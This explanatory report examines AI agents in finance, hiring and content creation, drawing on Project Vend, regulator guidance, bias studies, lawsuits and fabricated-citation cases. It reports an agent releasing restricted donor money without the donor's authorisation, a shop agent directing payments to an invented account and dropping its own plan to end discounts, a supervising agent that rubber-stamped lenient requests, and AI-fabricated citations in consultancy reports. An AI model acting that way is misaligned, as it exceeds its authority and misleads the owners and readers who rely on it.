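In one APEX test, a donor had given an organisation $15,000 for a restricted purpose, and releasing the money required the donor's written authorisation. Claude Fable 5 treated a report by the organisation's own programme director as that authorisation and released the balance. The report was relevant, but the director was not entitled to give permission.

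A second agent is the natural remedy, and Anthropic tried something close to it in a small office shop that it ran with the AI safety company Andon Labs. *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in spring 2025, when an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose what to stock, set prices, contacted suppliers (played by Andon Labs) and talked to customers. The shop lost money. The agent priced metal cubes below cost without researching them, let customers talk it into discounts and gave some items away. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. When someone pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense because almost all the customers were Anthropic employees, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

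The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added a chief executive agent that set targets for the shopkeeper and had to approve financial decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop was still giving money away. Both agents ran on the same model and, in Anthropic's view, shared many of the same weaknesses.

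In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The proposal had nominally passed a second review, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

The shop did become more profitable. Anthropic credits procedures more than the chief executive. The shopkeeper had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect a customer's payment before ordering. It had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to make the purchases. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Many of the customers were also trying to trick the agent for fun, whereas a finance department faces fewer pranks but more serious fraud.

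Two agents can therefore reproduce the paperwork of separation of duties without its main benefit. Using a model from another developer for the second agent would help somewhat, although leading models from different developers often made identical mistakes in Toloka's test of business tasks. Limits in the payment software are more dependable. The software can stop the agent that prepares an invoice from changing a supplier's bank details or releasing money, and it can refuse any payment that exceeds the value of the goods received. A person can then concentrate on new suppliers and changed bank details, where a careful phone call is far more useful than rereading the invoice.

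### Checking every transaction

The best argument for using agents in finance may be checking, where people often look at only a small part of the work. Auditors usually examine a sample of transactions because reading every document would cost too much. A sample can be good enough to judge whether the accounts as a whole are reliable, but it is a poor way to find a few duplicate payments.

Suppose a company pays 10,000 invoices a year and 20 of them are duplicates. An auditor who examines 60 will probably see none of the 20. An agent that reads all 10,000 and recognises 90% of duplicates will find 18. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other invoices, that adds about 100 good ones. An employee would have to check roughly 118 invoices to recover 18 payments, which is a good use of a few days. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the employee would have to check more than 1,000 and might well stop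 reading carefully.

Ordinary software can already compare every invoice number and amount cheaply and consistently. Agents are useful when duplicate invoices don't look identical, for instance when a supplier sends the same bill under a new number with a slightly different description. They can also read a contract to check whether the supplier charged the agreed price.

*AuditBench*, a test of language models as auditors, starts from the observation that human auditors frequently miss errors despite extensive checks. The models it tested also struggled, particularly to explain errors and complete an audit. An agent that can't recognise a kind of error will miss it however many invoices it reads, so a report that it had checked "100% of transactions" would give false reassurance.

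AI can also help with compliance checks, in which a bank has to establish who its customers are, compare their names with sanctions lists and investigate unusual payments. According to the FSB, firms have told authorities that AI made identity checks faster and more accurate. The FSB adds that a firm that doesn't adopt AI may be less able to control fraud. That seems right, since criminals can use AI to produce more false documents than a team of employees could read.

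As with refunds, complaints reveal only some of the mistakes a bank's agent makes. Customers will complain if it wrongly freezes their accounts, but a money launderer won't report a payment it should have blocked. If the bank adjusts the agent in response to complaints, the agent will gradually become more lenient, while the bank's figures for customer satisfaction and processing time improve.

### What financial regulators expect

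FINRA included agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. In its summary of the report, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or follow a chain of steps too complicated to trace afterwards. Ruppert adds that a general-purpose agent may lack the specialist knowledge a task requires, mishandle sensitive data, or pursue a badly designed goal in a way that harms investors. Existing problems with language models, such as invented facts and bias, also apply.

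FINRA's report advises firms using generative AI to log prompts and answers, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). For agents, firms should also consider restricting access, tracking actions and limiting behaviour, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. If a firm discovers in October that a bookkeeping entry posted in March was wrong, it needs the version record to identify which agent posted it.

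FINRA hasn't created new rules for agents. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, as saying that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". A brokerage firm can't excuse a wrong trade because an agent made it, and it has to decide for itself how much human review is enough.

The FSB's June 2026 draft guidance proposed that a person approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, Reuters reported. The final guidance, published on 15 October, is not binding. It calls for closer oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers for an agent to seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A threshold based only on the amount would miss a fraudster who sends many small invoices, so a change of bank details should probably trigger approval whatever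 the sum.

The board also dropped the draft's idea that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final version, it warns instead that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This change is sensible because a bank that thinks of its agents as staff might assign the request to one and the approval to another and believe it had separated the duties.

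Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published guidance on AI agents on 24 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, firms and their senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the agent, and must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has and how they control it. The regulator can fine firms and ban individuals who break its existing rules. Its data chief, Jessica Rusu, had already said in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that it would rely on those rules, including its regime for holding senior managers to account.

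The guidance also covers customers' own agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they take on if they do. To accept such a payment safely, a bank has to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and how much the agent may spend, none of which it can learn from a correct password.

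## Human resources: screening, interviews and staff requests

Human resources departments use AI at almost every stage of employment, from job advertisements to redundancies. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes systems that draft messages to candidates, write interview questions and summarise transcripts, and newer ones that hold a conversation and adapt their questions to the answers. Other systems rank applications, answer employees' questions about pay and leave, or supply scores for appraisals and redundancies.

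Answering staff questions is much like customer service, with similar mistakes. An agent might wrongly tell an employee that she can't take unpaid leave, or reveal a colleague's salary. Job advertisements are easier to check because a manager can read them before publication, though the employer won't hear from people put off by a badly worded one. The most serious decisions are about who gets or loses a job, and employers often have no way to discover mistakes in those decisions.

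### When a ranking becomes a rejection

Some screening systems score or rank applications and leave the decision to a recruiter. Others reject applicants without human review. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, used hiring software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, according to Mondaq's *A New Storm For Employers May Be Forming In The California Sunshine*. In 2023 the company settled a lawsuit over this with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law. According to the agency's complaint, one rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. Changing one detail was enough to expose such a crude rule, but it would reveal much less about a system that weighs hundreds of details.

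The difference between recommending and rejecting candidates shrinks as the number of applications grows. If 2,000 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 50 applications at the top of the list, the other 1,950 go unread, even though the software rejected no one. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports 34,493 applications for a single junior engineering post, and describes it as unavoidable that recruiters would filter so many by rules of thumb, such as looking mainly at candidates who had passed an AI interview. An employer that wants to know how much its software decides should count how many of the rejected applications somebody opened.

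*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation if a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. It notes that this doesn't show the reviewed decisions were more accurate or fairer, and recruiters can be too ready to follow the AI's advice.

### Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done

An employer observes only the people it hires, so it can learn that it hired someone unsuitable but not that it rejected a good applicant. Mistakes in customer service and finance are easier to detect, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may complain, and a finance department can compare its ledger with the bank statement.

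Suppose a call centre receives 1,000 applications, hires the 100 people its agent recommends and finds that 70 of them do well. That 70% success rate doesn't show whether the agent screened well, because the centre doesn't know how the other 900 applicants would have done.

| | If the agent is good | If the agent is nearly useless |
|---|---|---|
| Hired and did well | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Rejected but would have done well | 90 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
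| Would have done well in the whole pool | 16% | 61% |

The manager's records are identical in both cases. In the first, the agent has found most of the few suitable people, and hiring at random would have mostly picked unsuitable ones. In the second, hiring at random would have worked almost as well as using the agent, which has turned away 540 people who could have done the job.

Learning from experience can make this worse. If some of the people hired after a long career break leave early, the employer may tell the agent to avoid such applicants. The employer then hires none of them, so it never sees evidence that most would have stayed.

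The most direct remedy is to hire a few rejected applicants at random. If the call centre hired 50 of the 900 it rejected, it would expect about five to do well in the first case and about 30 in the second, a large enough difference to tell the cases apart. But few managers will want to hire people their own system advised against, and for a surgeon or a pilot this would plainly be unacceptable. An easier option is to have some rejected applicants interviewed by someone who doesn't know what the agent recommended. This would show whether the agent and the interviewer disagree, but not which of them is right.

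### What happens when only the name changes

Researchers can test whether a system treats similar people differently even if they don't know how rejected applicants would have performed. They take a CV, change a name or another detail that shouldn't matter, and compare the scores. This kind of bias was already a concern in 2018, when Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool, trained mostly on men's CVs, that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

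Language models produce less obvious patterns of bias. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, matched about 500 CVs to a similar number of job descriptions. They used models that turn text into numbers so that software can measure how alike two documents are. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the statistical tests and names associated with women in 11.1%. These percentages don't measure how much a name would lower an applicant's chance of an interview.

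An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five chat models score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower. They estimated that this could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. With a two-point gap, if an employer shortlists 10% of one group and 8% of an equally qualified group, candidates in the second group are a fifth less likely to be shortlisted.

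The direction of the bias changed again when Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to the instructions, such as a description of the company's culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* reports that models that had looked fair with simple instructions then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Deleting names would not fully solve the problem, because the models also picked up clues such as which college a candidate had attended. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

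These audits tested models that developers have since replaced, and their results differ on which groups are disadvantaged. I wouldn't expect a current model to have the same biases, but there is little reason to expect it to have none. A supplier's audit of a model is weak evidence about an employer's own system, since adding a paragraph about company culture to the instructions may be enough to change the result. Employers have to test the model with the instructions they use.

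A newer concern is that models rate their own writing above other people's. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) started with 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common, and found that models generally rated their own versions above equivalent ones by people or by other models. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs.

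An applicant could gain an advantage by guessing which model the employer uses and writing the application with it. The employer may then mistake such applicants for unusually clear communicators. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends testing whether a system gives the same result when the style of an application changes but its meaning doesn't. An employer can do this easily by having several models rewrite 100 old applications and checking whose rankings change. An ordinary discrimination audit would leave this test out, because people who write their own CVs aren't a legally protected group.

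### AI interviewers in the Philippines

The strongest evidence in favour of AI in hiring comes from interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer-service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two.

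The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics and room for follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. For both AI and human interviews, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment tested only the agent's ability to collect information.

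| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants assigned | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later (about 54 per 1,000 applicants, compared with 46). Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be worse.

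In both groups, about 82% of those who began the job were still there after a month. The gain came from more applicants receiving offers and more of them starting work. The equal retention suggests that recruiters hadn't simply lowered their standards for the agent's interviews, because the extra employees should then have left sooner. In the revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The usual interviews seem to have made the firm miss out on some good employees, a mistake that employers normally can't see. The experiment revealed it because the two groups of applicants were alike at the start.

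One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that the AI's interviews covered more topics, a median of nine against five for the recruiters, who more often ended an interview early because the applicant failed some requirement. After AI interviews, recruiters gave slightly higher scores, mainly because they gave the lowest score less often, and they relied less on the interview and more on the language test when deciding on an offer. But they knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so the scores may be higher partly because recruiters judged their own interviews differently from someone else's.

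Applicants mostly didn't mind being interviewed by an AI. When offered a choice, 78% picked the AI, perhaps because it could interview them straight away. Those who chose it had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a person. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported sex discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter, but only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so the difference is suggestive at best. 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical failures. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also needed about twice as long to review an AI interview, so the firm saved less of their time than it might appear.

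The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there. The type of job is a more important limit. Call centres lose staff constantly and can hire almost anyone who is good enough, so an extra offer to one applicant doesn't take a job from another. A company with three vacancies would still hire three people, and would benefit only if the AI helped it choose better ones. Jabarian suggests in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice agents are best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

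### Better shortlists, fewer applicants

Aka and colleagues tested whether AI interviews improve the choice of candidates for technical jobs. Their experiments used a platform made by micro1, where two of the researchers work. In the first, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes, and the researchers randomly decided whether the recruiter would see the resulting report or only the CV and an automated score. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which group each candidate came from.

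Of the candidates recruiters chose with the report, 46% passed that interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. In the second experiment, which made the AI interview part of a live application process, the difference was 20 percentage points. Both estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1 to 34 points for the first and a range that includes zero for the second. The researchers also didn't measure job performance, which passing an interview doesn't guarantee.

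Part of the benefit probably comes from checking applicants' claims about themselves. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill, such as JavaScript, in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who scored 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had a given skill. Interviews that ask applicants to demonstrate a skill become more useful to employers as more applicants use language models to polish their CVs.

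But three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. Aka and colleagues think completion mostly reflects how keen people are to find a new job. Five months later, 21% of those who completed the interview and failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who didn't complete it. That fits their explanation, but an employer may well want to hire people who are content in a good job and reluctant to spend 40 minutes talking to software.

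Aka and colleagues cite an experiment by Avery and others with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate cut the share who continued their application by about 53%, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. Applicants who drop out don't appear even among the employer's rejections, so an employer that compares men's and women's interview scores could find no difference and miss that many women had already left.

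### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over AI screening is against Workday, which supplies human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used the software. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that some of the rejections arrived within hours.

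Mobley and the applicants who joined him mainly rely on disparate impact, the legal principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful, even if nobody meant to discriminate, when it falls more heavily on a protected group and the job doesn't require it. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday's tools learned from past hiring data and applied the same logic across employers. Workday denies this. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control.

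No court has ruled on whether Workday's software discriminated. The arguments so far have been about who can sue and whether they can sue together. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the rest of the case against Workday go ahead, although other companies did the hiring. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she let most of the claims under California law proceed, even for people who live and applied elsewhere, because the applicants allege that Workday ran the tools from California. The following month she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on the age claims, as Morse (2026) reported in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*.

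In September the applicants asked the judge to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked her to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its 15,000 members could still sue individually, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over one rejected application.

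The dispute concerns three features. One compares the skills in a CV with those in a job posting, another grades how well an application fits, and the third finds earlier applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Workday argues that each employer decides whether to switch these features on and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It also points out that the applicants describe the same treatment, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

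That last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly describe rejections, whatever the software did. A useful test would compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants for similar jobs, with the features on and off. But Workday says that the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages, and that the applicants' own expert didn't analyse age. Workday is right that an applicant can't tell from a rejection whether software contributed to it, but that is an obstacle for people with good claims too.

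### The redundancy scores at Meta

When making redundancies, unlike when hiring, an employer already knows the people and has years of evidence about their work, some of which a score may leave out. On 13 July 2026, 26 Meta employees who had received redundancy notices sued the company, which was cutting about 8,000 jobs. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* reports their claim that Meta chose people with the help of internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and other activity, measures of how much AI each employee used, and performance rankings partly produced by algorithms. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as for illness or a new baby, and had requested or received adjustments for a disability.

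Their central argument is that ranking employees by total output penalises those who take leave. An employee who completes 20 pieces of work a month has 120 after six months. A colleague who works at the same speed but spends three of those months on maternity leave has 60. A system that ranks them by total output puts the second employee far behind, even if it has no information about sex or pregnancy and calculates correctly. Dividing by the months worked would make them equal. The lawsuit alleges that Meta made no allowance for leave. Meta replies that people, not AI, made the decisions.

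The employees don't know how the selection worked. National Law Review's *AI in Workforce Decisions* notes that they allege the missing adjustment "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a claimant believes but can't yet prove. Meta has the evidence. Employers may also try to keep such evidence to themselves. The same article, written for companies, advises them to have lawyers commission any review of such a tool, so that its findings are more likely to remain confidential.

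Judge William Orrick refused to issue an emergency order stopping the redundancies, which began on 22 July. He found that losing a job was not the kind of irreparable harm that such an order requires, according to MyJoyOnline's *US judge won't block Meta from laying off workers*. A request for a longer-lasting order was still pending, and he said he might reconsider if the parties provided evidence of whether and how Meta had used AI. The main claims go to private arbitration, which Meta's contracts require employees to pursue individually, so the public may never learn what the scores contained.

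### What the law requires of employers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor performance. Suppliers must design such systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the systems' logs for at least six months, and tell applicants and staff that the systems are in use. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

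Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical and safety uses. The ban affects tools sold as able to read candidates' emotions from their faces. The EU's data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects on people since 2018, and its preamble lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

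The oversight duty will be hard to meet when there are many applicants. A recruiter who has an hour to review 2,000 rankings has less than two seconds for each, even with the authority to override them. The Act requires competence and authority, but it sets no minimum time per application.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it from February to June 2026, and then replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. Employers will have to tell applicants when automated technology plays a material part in a decision, explain its role after a rejection, and give them a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review. The explanation could matter most, since applicants such as Mobley have had to guess whether software was involved. Connecticut law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination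 claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

New York City's Local Law 144 is the oldest of these rules aimed at hiring software, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring or promotion decision must have had the tool independently audited within the past year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in advance. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 100 of 500 men and 70 of 500 women, the rates are 20% and 14%, and the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

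Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's inspectors had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The bias audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would miss the age discrimination alleged against Workday and the treatment of sick leave alleged against Meta. They also don't test whether a tool picks the right people, since choosing staff at random would also produce an impact ratio close to 1.

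## Content creation: reports, marketing and news copy

Rejected applicants rarely see how an employer decided, but anyone can read a published report. Mistakes in published writing can still last for months, because readers have to open the sources to find them and few do.

Organisations use AI to write product descriptions, advertisements, social media posts, research reports, news items, and legal and technical documents. Often an employee asks for a draft, edits it and decides whether to publish. An agent can also search for sources, choose among them, write the text and post it online. For the organisation, the important difference is whether the agent has permission to publish. A shop can correct a web page in a minute, so it might let an agent publish 2,000 short product descriptions but have a person approve anything that goes to a printer or a mailing list.

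Readers often can't tell whether a publisher has an editor approve articles or lets an AI agent publish them by itself. In June 2026 Techdirt carried a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a site called News-USA Today, which had quoted five non-existent EFF experts within two months. An agent may have published those articles by itself, or an editor may have approved them without phoning the EFF.

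### Typical errors

Suppose the shop asks an agent to write the web page for its kettle from the supplier's data sheet, and the agent adds the plausible-sounding claim that the kettle boils a litre of water in 90 seconds. That would take about 3.7 kilowatts, more than a British socket can supply. The claim could also break the law, since British and American advertising rules require a business to have evidence for factual claims before it makes them. The rules for food are stricter. The European Union allows only authorised health claims, so an agent could put the shop in breach by using a harmless-sounding phrase such as "good for your immune system" to describe a tea. A company is responsible for the information it gives customers on its website, as the Air Canada chatbot case showed.

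Other errors come from outdated or copied material. A model may name a chief executive who left last year, either because it doesn't search for current information or because its search finds an old page. An agent writing for a shop can also follow a manufacturer's or competitor's wording so closely that the shop infringes copyright without knowing it.

Similarity in style is harder to notice, because each text may be good on its own. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories were more similar to each other. Such similarity hardly matters in a shop's list of kettle dimensions, but it could make an advertising campaign easy to forget.

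In reports and legal documents, the main problems are with sources. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in American filings. About 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were quotations that no judge had written. The true share of misdescriptions is probably higher, because a lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the argument.

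Giving the model a library to search doesn't solve this. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. That article counted an answer as wrong if it was false or if the cited source didn't support it. The tools are now old, but a model can still make claims its source doesn't support whenever it summarises a real document.

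### Writing a claim and checking it

Before language models, polished writing was some evidence of care. A person who gave a page number had usually seen the page, and a careless author tended to leave signs such as clumsy sentences or missing dates. A model can give an invented reference a volume, an issue and a page range as neatly as a real one, so these details no longer show that anyone looked up the source.

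Writers also used to do some of the checking as they wrote, because they had to read their sources. Suppose a report with 60 citations takes a person 40 hours, including 15 hours of reading. An agent might draft it in ten minutes. Confirming that the 60 sources exist takes about an hour, and reading enough of each to see whether it supports the sentence takes another 15. The organisation still saves about 24 hours with a full check. Skipping the check saves nearly 40, and the report looks the same on the day of publication.

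Software can help check whether cited papers exist. For a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, researchers led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University automatically compared 21.6 million references with publication databases, according to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026). The tool flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts examined 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious, so flagged references still need checking. This method can't detect when a real paper is cited for something it doesn't contain.

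Checking a few references at random is more effective than it sounds, because finding one invented source is reason enough to check the rest. If six of a report's 60 references were bad, a reviewer who checked ten would have a 68% chance of finding at least one. An invented source in a published report therefore often suggests that nobody checked even a few.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

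In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department published Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. He could recognise them because he knew the field and the people in it, which most readers of a government report don't.

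Letters and emails later released by DEWR show that the department forwarded a journalist's list of the problems to Deloitte on 22 August. The report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. She confirmed that neither book existed, though she had written blog posts with similar titles. The report also cited an article by Carolyn Adams, with page numbers, that the journalist couldn't find. Terry Carney had published an article in the cited journal, but under another title. Deloitte had used it to justify advice about software design, but the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. According to Fortune (2025), the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

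The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte disclosed that it had also used AI to summarise a legal case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations. It said these uses had probably contributed to the errors. A model that completes a citation without having the source can fill in the missing details with plausible inventions. Nobody treated either use as risky, perhaps because both sound clerical.

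Deloitte's staff initially told the department that the mistakes were poorly transcribed references. According to the department, Deloitte's staff never said that AI was the cause. In a letter of apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department hadn't caught the errors before publication either.

Deloitte supplied a corrected version on 26 September, five weeks after the journalist's enquiry. The department demanded back the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11 or about 22% of the contract, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded it.

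Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings, and DEWR's (2025) notice about the new version mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The findings may well be sound, since much of the work was comparing the system's code with the rules it was meant to follow. But if Deloitte could remove invented sources without changing any conclusion, those sources had never supported the conclusions.

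A month later, Deloitte faced the same problem in Canada. A report on shortages of doctors and nurses attributed false studies to real researchers, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*.

### A reading list of invented books

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which didn't exist. It attributed the invented books to real authors, with descriptions that suited them. *The Last Algorithm*, about an AI system that becomes conscious, was attributed to the science fiction writer Andy Weir, and a novel called *Tidewater Dreams* to Isabel Allende.

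Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had produced the list for King Features, a company owned by Hearst that sells ready-made material to newspapers. He told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and that he normally checked the results but hadn't this time. King Features had a policy against using AI in this way and stopped working with him. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom hadn't written or approved the supplement. The paper didn't usually review such material because it assumed that the supplier had edited it.

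Readers who looked for the books discovered the mistake and posted pictures of the page on social media. Searching for all 15 titles in a bookshop's catalogue would have taken perhaps five minutes, so the time needed to check doesn't explain this failure. The writer, the supplier and the newspapers all had a chance to check, and the list looked more official each time it passed from one to the next. A reader who saw it under the *Sun-Times* name had good reason to think that an editor had read it.

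### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025 KPMG, another large consultancy, published a report on AI agents titled *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. It withdrew the report about eight months later, after researchers at GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined its sources. According to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*, only five of 45 citations correctly pointed to the cited source. The others were misleading, partly fabricated or too vague to check.

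On those figures, a reviewer who checked one citation at random would have had an 89% chance of finding a problem, and checking two would have raised the chance to 99%. Whatever review KPMG carried out is very unlikely to have included opening the sources.

GPTZero benefits commercially from finding such errors, but the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London independently told the *Financial Times* that the KPMG report's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading. The report also said that the airline Emirates had a chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot assistant introduced in 2023, and it can't change bookings. This kind of error is hard to notice because the name and the airline are right, so a quick search would seem to confirm the story. KPMG said that it expected staff to check AI-generated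 content and was reviewing how the report came to be published.

A month earlier EY had withdrawn a Canadian marketing study on loyalty schemes that cited a non-existent McKinsey report, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports that critics accused Accenture in November of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. Consultancies publish a great deal, and a company that sells detection software gets more attention by catching a famous firm, so these cases don't show that consultancies make more mistakes than other organisations.

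Public bodies have also published documents with faulty sources. South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 sources did not exist, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. The EU's cybersecurity agency published a report in which 26 of the 492 footnotes were incorrect. A reviewer who checked ten of the 492 at random would have had only about a 42% chance of finding an error.

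### The database of court filings

Court filings provide the longest record of invented sources, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every cited case. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected court decisions about invented sources since April 2025. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

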